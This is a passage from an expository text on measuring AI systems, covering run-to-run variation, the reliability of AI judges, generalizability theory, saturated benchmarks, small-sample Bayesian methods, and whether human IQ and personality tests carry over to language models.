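Reasoning effort is another setting that can change without anyone noticing. It controls how much working a model generates before it answers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not set it, so their models ran at the default, which was the highest level for both GLM models. A team that chose a lower level would be testing a different system, even though the model's name was the same.

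The provider of a hosted model can also replace or reconfigure it while keeping the name. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to run, and no record shows which they chose. Their figures for run-to-run variation therefore include the effect of any such change during the experiment, and the size of that effect is unknown. In one comparison, they ran the smaller model the day before the larger one, so an overnight update would have looked like part of the difference between the two models.

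A tester can avoid this by downloading an open model and keeping the files. With a hosted model, the tester can run a fixed set of questions at intervals, repeating them enough times in each session to tell a real change from the usual variation. People also change between tests, but usually more gradually than a hosted model, which its provider can replace overnight.

### When the grader is a model

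Some answers, such as essays or advice, have to be judged, and testers increasingly use AI models to do this. These judges add variation of their own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three in ten questions, but on one question 56% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common one. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so judges may well be more consistent when one answer is clearly better. For these close pairs, it took an average of 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

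Two different judges can also disagree. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the questions, which sounds respectable until one considers how often they would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but used each verdict as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Yagubyan's study it was 0.51, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. The judges' actual agreement was 25 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 49.

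Kappa suits verdicts such as "safe" or "A is better". For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between gradings of the same answer)

This is the same reliability coefficient, with student answers in place of test-takers. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models each grade 996 short science answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4.

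| Grader | ICC for a single run | Identical scores on two runs | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.935 | 36% | 0.24 |
| Qianwen | 0.945 | 41% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 72% | 0.10 |

GPT had a high ICC of 0.935, even though it gave the same answer the same score barely a third of the time. This is possible because the ICC compares the changes between runs with the differences between answers. Each score is the average of five ratings, so a change of one point in a single rating moves the score by 0.2 and breaks the exact match. But 0.2 is small compared with the differences between answers, since GPT's average score was 3.18 for correct answers and 0.86 for those that had nothing to do with science. For example, if three answers score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 on one run and 1.2, 2.2 and 2.8 on the next, the ICC is 0.97 although every score has changed.

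A researcher who wants to rank the answers can rely on GPT's scores, but they are less reliable for a teacher who uses a pass mark. Zhao and Li counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 3.0. GPT's average score for correct answers was less than 0.2 above that, so an ordinary difference between runs could change the result for many students.

An ICC is higher for the average of several runs than for a single run (0.977 instead of 0.935 for GPT), and papers sometimes put the higher figure in the abstract. The version of the ICC that Zhao and Li used, like a retest correlation, does not change when all the answers shift by the same amount.

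### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

A grader can be consistent and still give marks that are too high or too low. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had an AI agent grade 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart, and found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.96 between the two sets of marks. On another 20 papers from the same exam, the agent's marks averaged 0.68 points higher out of 20 than the lecturer's. The lecturer was the only human marker and may have been strict, but regrading the papers with the same agent would not have revealed the gap.

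Differences between judges often persist when a test is repeated, because some judges are consistently stricter than others. Messing had three AI judges rate responses in a safety benchmark and found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, differences in strictness between judges were about ten times as large as the variation between repeated generations. Running the same judge a hundred times makes its average score more precise but does not correct for how strict or lenient that judge is.

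Averaging several judges' marks helps if the judges err in different directions, but they may share the same errors. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*). All three models marked the weakest work too generously and the strongest too harshly, so averaging their marks did not remove the error. Agreement with the human markers also varied between universities, from 0.62 at Cambridge to 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan for the best method, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A successful trial at one university is therefore weak evidence that the method will work at another.

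Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, is the best-known systematic error of AI judges. In Yagubyan's study, one judge preferred the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. Repeating the comparison in the same order does not reveal the bias and can make the judge look more reliable. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty shuffled the answers for each new question but kept the order fixed across the 100 repetitions, so any preference for a position would have raised their reliability figures. Agreement with a second judge does not rule out the bias either, since both judges may share it.

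Testers can check whether order affects the judge by showing it each pair again in reverse order and seeing whether the two verdicts contradict each other. Some contradictions will be random variation, so testers can also repeat some pairs in the original order. If reversing the order produces many more contradictions than repeating it does, the judge has a position bias. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomising the order and averaging the verdicts, which turns the bias into random error that more repetitions can reduce.

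Swapping the order of the answers reveals only order bias. A judge biased toward long answers will choose the longer one in either position and pass the check every time. Detecting this bias requires pairs of answers whose quality is already known, including some in which human experts preferred the shorter answer.

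## How is the reliability of an AI score worked out?

A score depends on the choice of questions, the judge, the wording of the prompt and random variation between runs. To work out how reliable the score is, a tester has to measure how much each of these affects it. The standard method is generalizability theory, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in a 1972 book. Classical test theory combines everything except the true score into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory divides the error into variance components, one for each source. Testers can use these components to predict how reliable the test would be with more questions, judges or runs.

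The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix what the score describes: the version of the model, its prompt, tools and reasoning effort.
2. Choose the population of systems to compare, and the universe of items, judges and prompts to which the result should apply.
3. Run every system on every item, with repeated trials.
4. Estimate the variance components.
5. Combine them into a reliability coefficient.
6. Change the numbers of items, judges and runs to reduce the largest errors.

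### Model or system?

The choice in step 1 can change the coefficient greatly. Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview disappeared when the scaffold changed, so it matters whether a leaderboard is meant to rank models or combinations of model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the reliability of both kinds of ranking for nine agent benchmarks. Reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of the combinations, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models based on the same results.

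Both sets of figures are correct. If a company will use the scaffold from the test, a model that happens to suit that scaffold is better for the company, so its advantage counts as a real difference. If the company plans to build its own scaffold, the same advantage counts as error, because it may disappear. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, so this error had little chance to average out, and adding tasks would hardly reduce it. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

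The universe in step 2 is all the items, judges and prompts that the tester would have accepted as equally good. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, points out that a reworded grading instruction belongs to the universe only if it leaves the marking criteria unchanged, since adding a criterion makes it a different test.

A tester who will always use the same judges can treat them as fixed, which makes their shared tastes part of what the score measures. In Kishore's simulated example, with three AI judges and four prompts, this raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure supports a narrower claim about what those three judges prefer.

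### Why one trial per item is not enough

In a crossed design, every model answers every item and every judge grades every model. If one judge graded only Claude's answers and another graded only Gemini's, nobody could tell whether the higher-scoring model was better or its judge was more lenient.

The trials need repeating for a different reason, which is to separate a model's particular strengths from luck. Suppose that two models each get 50 right out of 100 questions that models in general find equally hard. Model A has strengths on particular questions, which statisticians call a model-by-item interaction, and it gets the same 50 right every time. Model B has an even chance on every question, so it would get a different set right if tested again. A single trial can't distinguish the two models, because it produces only one right or wrong answer to each question.

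The tester can still calculate a coefficient from single trials, because both kinds of error shrink at the same rate as the test gets longer. But single trials can't show whether rerunning the same items would help, because reruns average out luck but not peculiar strengths, and single trials don't separate the two. In the coding tests of *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five about 80% of the time. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin of error by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Two or three runs were enough to show this. More reruns are worthwhile on that benchmark only if a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs.

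Each repeated trial also has to produce a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 350,000 gradings from nine AI judges and found that, at first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service connecting the study to the judges was storing responses and resending them. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that AI judges are almost perfectly consistent.

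### Estimating the components

Models' average scores differ partly because the models differ and partly because some error remains in each average. The tester can work out how much error remains from the scatter of the individual results, after allowing for each model's overall level and each item's difficulty:

variance between models = variance of the average scores − (scatter of individual results / number of items)

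Suppose the models' averages on a 100-item test have a variance of 5.5 and the scatter has a variance of 150. Dividing 150 by the 100 items gives an error variance of 1.5 in the averages, and subtracting that from 5.5 leaves a variance of 4 for the real differences between models. Designs with judges and repeated runs need more subtractions of the same kind. When some results are missing, as they usually are on leaderboards, researchers fit a statistical model that estimates all the variances together.

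These estimates can be very imprecise when they are based on few systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.25 for a set of safety benchmarks, calculated from five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. With an interval that wide, the safety scores could be useless for ranking models or very good for it.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI judges mark models' answers to open-ended questions out of 100, and that each judge marks a freshly generated answer. A pilot study gives four variance components, in squared points:

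- **Model, 4:** real differences in the models' general level.
- **Model × item, 60:** peculiar strengths and weaknesses on particular questions.
- **Model × judge, 1:** particular judges' liking for particular models.
- **Residual, 90:** luck, together with anything peculiar to one combination of model, item and judge.

The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the variance in final scores that comes from real differences between models. Each error component is divided by the number of things it averages over:

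G = model / (model + model × item / items + model × judge / judges + residual / (items × judges))

In the formula, "model × item" and "model × judge" are names of components, while "items × judges" means the number of items multiplied by the number of judges. A single grading has a reliability of 4/155, or about 0.03, so one marked answer is almost useless for telling which model is better. The tester can collect 400 gradings per model and has to decide how to divide them.

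| Design | Error from items | Error from judges | Residual error | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, 1 judge | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.225 | 0.74 |
| 100 items, 4 judges | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.79 |
| 200 items, 2 judges | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.80 |

The longest test is the least reliable of the three. Averaging over 400 items shrinks the components of 60 and 90 to a fraction of a point. The model-by-judge component is much smaller, but averaging doesn't reduce it because the test has only one judge.

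The formula leaves out differences in question difficulty and judge strictness because all the models get the same questions and judges. These differences do matter if a model has to reach a fixed mark, since a lenient judge can raise every model's score above it. The coefficient for that purpose includes them as error and is therefore lower. For a single grading in Kishore's simulated example, it is 0.67 instead of 0.74.

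Messing used this kind of calculation to redesign a safety benchmark in which most of the uncertainty came from the choice of judge. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. On MMLU, where the choice of questions mattered most, the best plan was to use every available question once and then spend the remaining money on new prompt wordings. With larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording.

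### The limit of a single judge

With one judge and an infinite number of items, the only error left in the example is the model-by-judge component. The coefficient is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80, and a test with one judge cannot exceed that, however many items it has.

Anand estimated this limit for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that AI judges grade. Every judge in the study used the same 0-to-5 scale. The limit was 0.60 when the universe of judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 when it contained only six current models. To reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions, a tester would need 25 judges from the wider universe or five from the narrower one. A published reliability figure for a judged benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which judges the testers would have accepted.

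Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own grading instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some questions, the number needed fell from 18 to three in a matched comparison. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, although that figure comes from only 11 systems. It also made judges favor whichever answer came first by 8.6 percentage points, more than the median improvement of 7 points in the published comparisons of this type that Anand collected.

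A study with one judge cannot distinguish the judge's liking for a certain model from a real difference between models. In the worked example, that liking recurs on all 400 items, so the tester would estimate the variance between models as 5 instead of 4 and report a reliability of 0.93. That figure holds only for measuring this one judge's preferences, while the figure for other judges is 0.74. In Kishore's simulation, five runs with the same judge and prompt likewise agree at about 0.93, but the coefficient for generalizing to other judges and prompts is 0.74.

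### Spearman–Brown and Cronbach's alpha

Many papers use two older formulas that need less data. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is K times as long:

new reliability = K × old reliability / (1 + (K − 1) × old reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80, which would rise to 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. Making a test K times as long multiplies the variance of the true total scores by K², but the variance of the errors only by K. Reliability therefore rises with length, though each doubling adds less than the one before.

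The Spearman–Brown formula works only if all the error averages out as items are added. In the worked example, a test with 100 items and one judge has a reliability of 0.62. The formula predicts 0.86 for 400 items, but the true figure is 0.74 because the same judge scores all of them. The prediction would be right if each additional 100 items had a new judge.

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, the agreement among items in a single sitting. For a test with n items,

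alpha = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If scores on the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If the same models tend to do well on all the items, the total varies more. Suppose a test has 50 items and half the models get each item right. Each item has a variance of 0.25, so the sum is 12.5. If the number of right answers has a variance of 58, then alpha is 50/49 × (1 − 12.5/58), or 0.80.

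Alpha tends to be too low when some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do, as is common in AI benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab prefers a related coefficient, McDonald's omega, which gives each item its own weight. But alpha can be much too high for the tester's purpose, because anything that recurs across items counts as a real difference. In the worked example with 400 items and one judge, alpha would be the misleading 0.93. Contamination can also raise alpha.

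### The same error among different models

Reliability is lower when the models being compared have similar scores, even if the error stays the same. With a standard error of 1.6 points, reliability is 0.99 for a mix of old and new models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.36 for leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of 2. The maker of a benchmark could therefore report higher reliability by adding some weak models to the study.

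Anand's 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to the newest ones. On MT-Bench, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in individual scores across the whole group, and 2.8% among current leading models. A single judge would put two neighbours in the true top ten in the wrong order between 45% and 49% of the time, which is little better than chance. Hardy and colleagues recommend re-estimating reliability whenever the group of competing models changes.

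A buyer comparing two models may find the smallest difference the test can detect more useful than the coefficient. This difference is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error. Unlike the coefficient, it does not depend on how much the other models vary, and a study can usually estimate it more precisely. In Anand's data, its margin of error was about 7%, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems. In the worked example with 200 items and two judges, the standard error is √1.025, or about 1.01 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 points.

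Many published improvements are smaller than this kind of threshold. With a single judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, Anand's thresholds were between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a five-point range, while the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28. Most of those papers used other tests, whose thresholds may differ, but 17 used MT-Bench, and all 17 improvements were below its threshold.

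### When nearly every answer is right

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models answer almost everything correctly. Item response models, which psychologists use to estimate ability and item difficulty on the same scale, show why precision then collapses. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. An item's information, meaning how much it adds to the precision of the ability estimate, is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0099 when p is 99%. More elaborate versions multiply it by the square of a number for how well the item discriminates. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items, it is 0.2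 when the model has a 50% chance on each and 1.0 when it has a 99% chance on each. If the abilities of the models being compared have an SD of 1, the reliability is 0.96 in the first case and roughly zero in the second.

It takes more questions to tell two models apart when both get almost everything right. If one model gets 50% of questions right and another gets 67%, the second has twice the odds of success, and the difference becomes statistically significant after about 65 questions each. Models that get 99% and 99.5% right are just as far apart on the ability scale, because the odds again double. But in 100 questions they make on average 1 mistake and half a mistake, so it takes about 2,300 questions to separate them.

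If two models get every item right, no statistical method can separate them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated test-takers, a quarter of whom had perfect scores. A new scale did no better than the usual one because the perfect scorers' answers were identical. Precision can also fall well before scores are perfect. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found that the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, measured middling models most precisely and the two or three strongest much less precisely.

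A single overall coefficient can hide this loss of precision among the best models. The remedy is to add questions that those models sometimes get wrong. Anand kept the 38 of 71 questions on which systems' scores differed most. The variance between systems was then about ten times as large as on MT-Bench. However, each system's strengths on particular questions also mattered more, and the test was still slightly less reliable than Arena-Hard, the best of the three public benchmarks in the study.

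### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply some of these ideas to ordinary accuracy scores. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider set of similar questions.

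Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different 100 questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed set of questions needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer whose users will ask new questions needs generalized accuracy.

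The usual method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives a margin of error that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running several trials per question and analyzing them correctly narrows both margins. Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, close relatives of the Rasch model. These predict the odds of a right answer from the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. In tests of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite), the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins of error. The extra precision is trustworthy only if the method's extra assumptions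 hold, and there are some ways to check them.

Mixed models also divide the variance of the results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether models can tell if arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. When answers are either right or wrong and the average is 83%, the two components must add up to about 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14, so if one is larger, the other is smaller. The division helps testers decide what to spend money on, because repeated runs improve reliability more for Formal Fallacies and new questions improve it more for Penguins in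 a Table.

GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, labels each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. These labels were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for the 22 models, and the typical difficulty was much the same at all levels. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a test-maker who wants questions that challenge the best models has to try them out on models and can't rely on an expert's opinion of what is hard.

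### Very small samples

Agent tests are often small because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute designed for small tests, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

The main idea is partial pooling, in which results from related tests influence one another. Suppose that an agent solves about half of all tasks, that its true success rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and that it solves four out of five tasks in cybersecurity. Five tasks are weak evidence, so a simplified calculation raises the cybersecurity estimate only from 50% to about 55%. If the agent had solved 80 out of 100, the estimate would be about 74%. Partial pooling therefore means that small samples produce fewer extreme estimates that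 disappear on retesting. However, if an agent really is exceptional at cybersecurity, its estimate will be too low until it has done more tasks.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so the tester starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and ends with a probability for each possible value. This is useful for safety thresholds. If a developer has promised to act when a model solves 25% of dangerous tasks, a score of 24.9% should hardly be more reassuring than 25.1%, and the probability that the true rate is above 25% is more informative than either score. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can matter a lot when there are only ten results, so Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating it openly and checking beforehand that it implies sensible results.

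In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The HiBayES estimate is about halfway between the scores for the two subjects, because it gives each subject equal weight rather than each question. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only "overall accuracy" won't know which one it is.

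Their rule of treating two models as equivalent if the range of plausible values for one lies entirely inside the range for the other looks unreliable for small samples. A model tested on only five tasks has such a wide range that it can easily contain another model's, and this may reflect only a lack of data. To show equivalence, the tester should calculate the range for the difference between the models and check that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

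### What the methods assume

| Method | What it provides | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman–Brown | Reliability of a longer or shorter test | New items are equivalent to the old ones, and all error averages out over items |
| Cronbach's alpha | Reliability from one sitting | Items reflect the shared property equally well, and their errors are unrelated |
| Generalizability theory | Reliability of a planned design | The items, judges and systems resemble random draws from the chosen universe |
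| Rasch model | Precision at each level of ability | One ability accounts for performance, and all items discriminate equally well |
| Mixed models, as in NIST AI 800-3 | Generalized accuracy and question difficulty | Difficulties follow the assumed distribution |
| HiBayES | Estimates from small or uneven samples | The related tests really are similar, and the prior is reasonable |

Random sampling is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. Benchmark-makers rarely draw items at random from a defined set. The 99 problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, for instance, came from the 100 newest free ones on a programming website. The systems are not independent draws either, since many are versions of the same model. The calculations therefore apply most safely to new questions that the same people might have produced in the same way. Hardy and colleagues similarly note that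 a result on their agent benchmarks that generalizes to more tasks of the same kind may not apply to the work agents do in practice.

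## Do tests made for humans measure the same thing in an AI system?

The evidence that gives IQ scores their meaning, including the norms and the correlations with job performance, all comes from people. Anyone can score an AI system's answers to an IQ test with the tables that examiners use for people, and the result may be highly repeatable, but that doesn't show that the score means what a person's IQ means.

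### The proposal that machines should take IQ tests

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed that intelligence tests should set the goal of AI research. They would count an agent as intelligent if and only if it excelled at all established, validated intelligence tests. They called building such agents Psychometric AI, and soon added tests of creativity and mechanical ability. Their robot, PERI, solved block puzzles like those in the Wechsler test within seconds, using an algorithm they had written for such puzzles.

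In 2011 IBM's Watson program beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Detterman (2011) responded in *A challenge to Watson* by offering, on behalf of intelligence researchers, to write new tests that would give a computer an actual IQ. At the easier level, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the harder level, they had to supply all the algorithms beforehand, and Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed this level.

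A very simple program, written for a student project in 2003, scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests with about 960 lines of code (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*). It could only complete series of letters or numbers and find a beginning or ending that fits several words. For a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it tried a list of familiar patterns until one fitted. On every other kind of question, it got the score expected from guessing.

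Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, explain that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. This is obviously true of a person, so test-makers never need to check it. But a computer could be just such a collection, and get a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

Detterman's harder level was meant to prevent this. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reply that the organisers would end up choosing whatever tasks computers did badly that year, and replacing them as computers improved. Like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, the test would show whether the test-taker was human, not how intelligent it was.

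The objection is weaker against today's language models, because the same model that answers IQ questions can also write software and translate novels. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, still holds that nobody can infer how a model solved a problem just from its success, since it may have used a method that works only on that test. Roitblat is right that success doesn't prove which method a model used, but it can be evidence, and if a system keeps succeeding at new kinds of problems, a collection of test-specific tricks becomes an unlikely explanation.

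### What AI systems score

The best-known results come from Tracking AI, a website that gives models the Mensa Norway test, a set of pattern puzzles that anyone can do online. In June 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 135, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025). By April 2026 Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and a vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro were tied for the highest score, at 145, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher.

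The test conditions differ from those for people. If a model refuses to answer, the site repeats the question up to ten times and scores the most recent answer, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The ten top models in June 2025 were text-only, so they must have worked from descriptions of the puzzles, which would have spared them some of the visual perception the test requires of people. Human norms for scores this high also rest on few people. Even the WAIS-5 sample of 2,020 people would include only about three with an IQ of 145 or more.

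In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave six models of the 2024 generation an adapted version of the WAIS-IV, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. Several models reached the maximum of 150 for working memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension but 81 for perceptual reasoning, where the other five models were below the first percentile. If the two indexes correlate at 0.6 in people, only about one person in a million would score at least 64 points higher for verbal comprehension than for perceptual reasoning. An average of Claude's two scores would describe neither ability. The researchers could not calculate a processing speed score because they had left out the subtests that must be done by hand.

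Some of the high scores are also hard to interpret. A person who repeats a string of digits has to remember them after hearing them once, whereas a model's prompt still contains them. The task may therefore require very little of whatever in a model corresponds to working memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote harder tests, with strings of up to 1,600 characters, compared with a maximum of eight or nine in the WAIS-IV. They chose rare words to make their vocabulary test harder, but the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones.

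Newer models did far better on these tests. The odds of a right answer were more than 50 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But progress was uneven, and was much faster on algebra problems written in words than on equivalent problems shown in pictures.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem whenever they take a test from one group of people to another. The condition they check is measurement invariance, which holds if

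P(score ≤ x | trait = t, group = g) = P(score ≤ x | trait = t)

for every score x, trait level t and group g. In other words, once we know a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing their group tells us nothing more about their likely score. A vocabulary item that becomes harder in translation breaks this condition.

Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers fit a model to the answers in each group:

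answer to an item = intercept + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Its intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, where zero is usually set at the average. If the loading is high in one group and near zero in the other, the item measures the trait in the first group and hardly at all in the second.

If the loadings are equal, a given difference in the trait has the same effect on answers in both groups. Comparing the groups' levels of the trait also requires equal intercepts. Suppose a chatbot's training makes it agree with every statement one point more strongly than a person with the same trait level would. Even if its loadings matched the human ones perfectly, its answers would be one point too high on every item.

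### Is it an "ontological error"?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is an "ontological error" to treat an AI system's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without revalidating the test for AI systems. Test-makers estimated the loadings on a human population, such as English-speaking adults, so the loadings may not apply to a language model. The construct may not apply either, since theories of personality describe creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

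Human-looking scores are weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in an AI system. On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, human averages are usually near the middle. A system that answers 4 to everything will also score near the middle, because the questionnaire reverses the scoring of some items. A 4 on "is talkative" stays a 4, a 4 on "is quiet" becomes a 2, and the two average 3.

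Sühr and colleagues report data on one item from such a questionnaire, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. When the researchers gave the 60-item questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, at a temperature of 1, the loading was 0.25. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's. In GPT-4's answers, the item was almost as strongly related to neuroticism (0.24) as to open-mindedness.

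One weakness of this comparison is that the human loading describes how 470 people differ from one another, whereas the GPT-4 loading describes how one model's answers vary from run to run. That variation is mostly noise from the random choice of words. One person who filled in the questionnaire a hundred times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, which could reflect a very stable disposition or a stock reply. They accept that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. Testing many models instead would require deciding what counts as a representative sample of models.

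However, Sühr and colleagues report that the human pattern also failed to appear when researchers created more variation by giving models different personas to play. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that loadings on 16 to 22 of 44 personality items differed even between pairs of models playing the same people. *MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about another personality test, partly because Cronbach's alpha was about as high as in people. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that alpha can be high even when the human factor structure is missing.

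Even conclusive evidence against invariance would show only that this questionnaire does not measure open-mindedness in GPT-4 as it does in people. GPT-4 might still have the trait, just as Indonesians might have verbal ability that an English vocabulary test in Jakarta failed to measure. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that language models have no personality. Their heart-rate monitor analogy suggests a stronger conclusion only because we already know that a robot arm has no heart. Nobody has comparable knowledge about reasoning in a language model. The error they identify is drawing a conclusion without evidence, so "ontological" seems too strong a word for it.

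Their loadings also come from a personality test and are weak evidence about ability tests, where findings are mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models often preserved much of the human order of item difficulty, though how much varied widely between subjects and tests. In one of these studies, ten models made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national exam look easier than they are for students. If every item became easier by the same amount, this would only mean that the models were more able than the students. A changed order is a more serious problem, because some items are then easier or harder for a model than expected from its general ability. The weak link between experts' difficulty labels and models' results on GPQA-Diamond suggests the same problem.

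### Comparing people and AI systems on tasks

People and machines can be compared without assuming that they share a trait. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* proposes measuring how rare a person has to be to match the machine. Of the roughly 4.1 million Americans born in a given year, about 7,000 qualify for the AIME, a mathematics competition, which is about one in 600 and corresponds to an IQ of 144. About one American every two years gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is one person in 8 million, which gives an "IQ-equivalent" of 177. In 2026 two AI systems, from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores under official grading.

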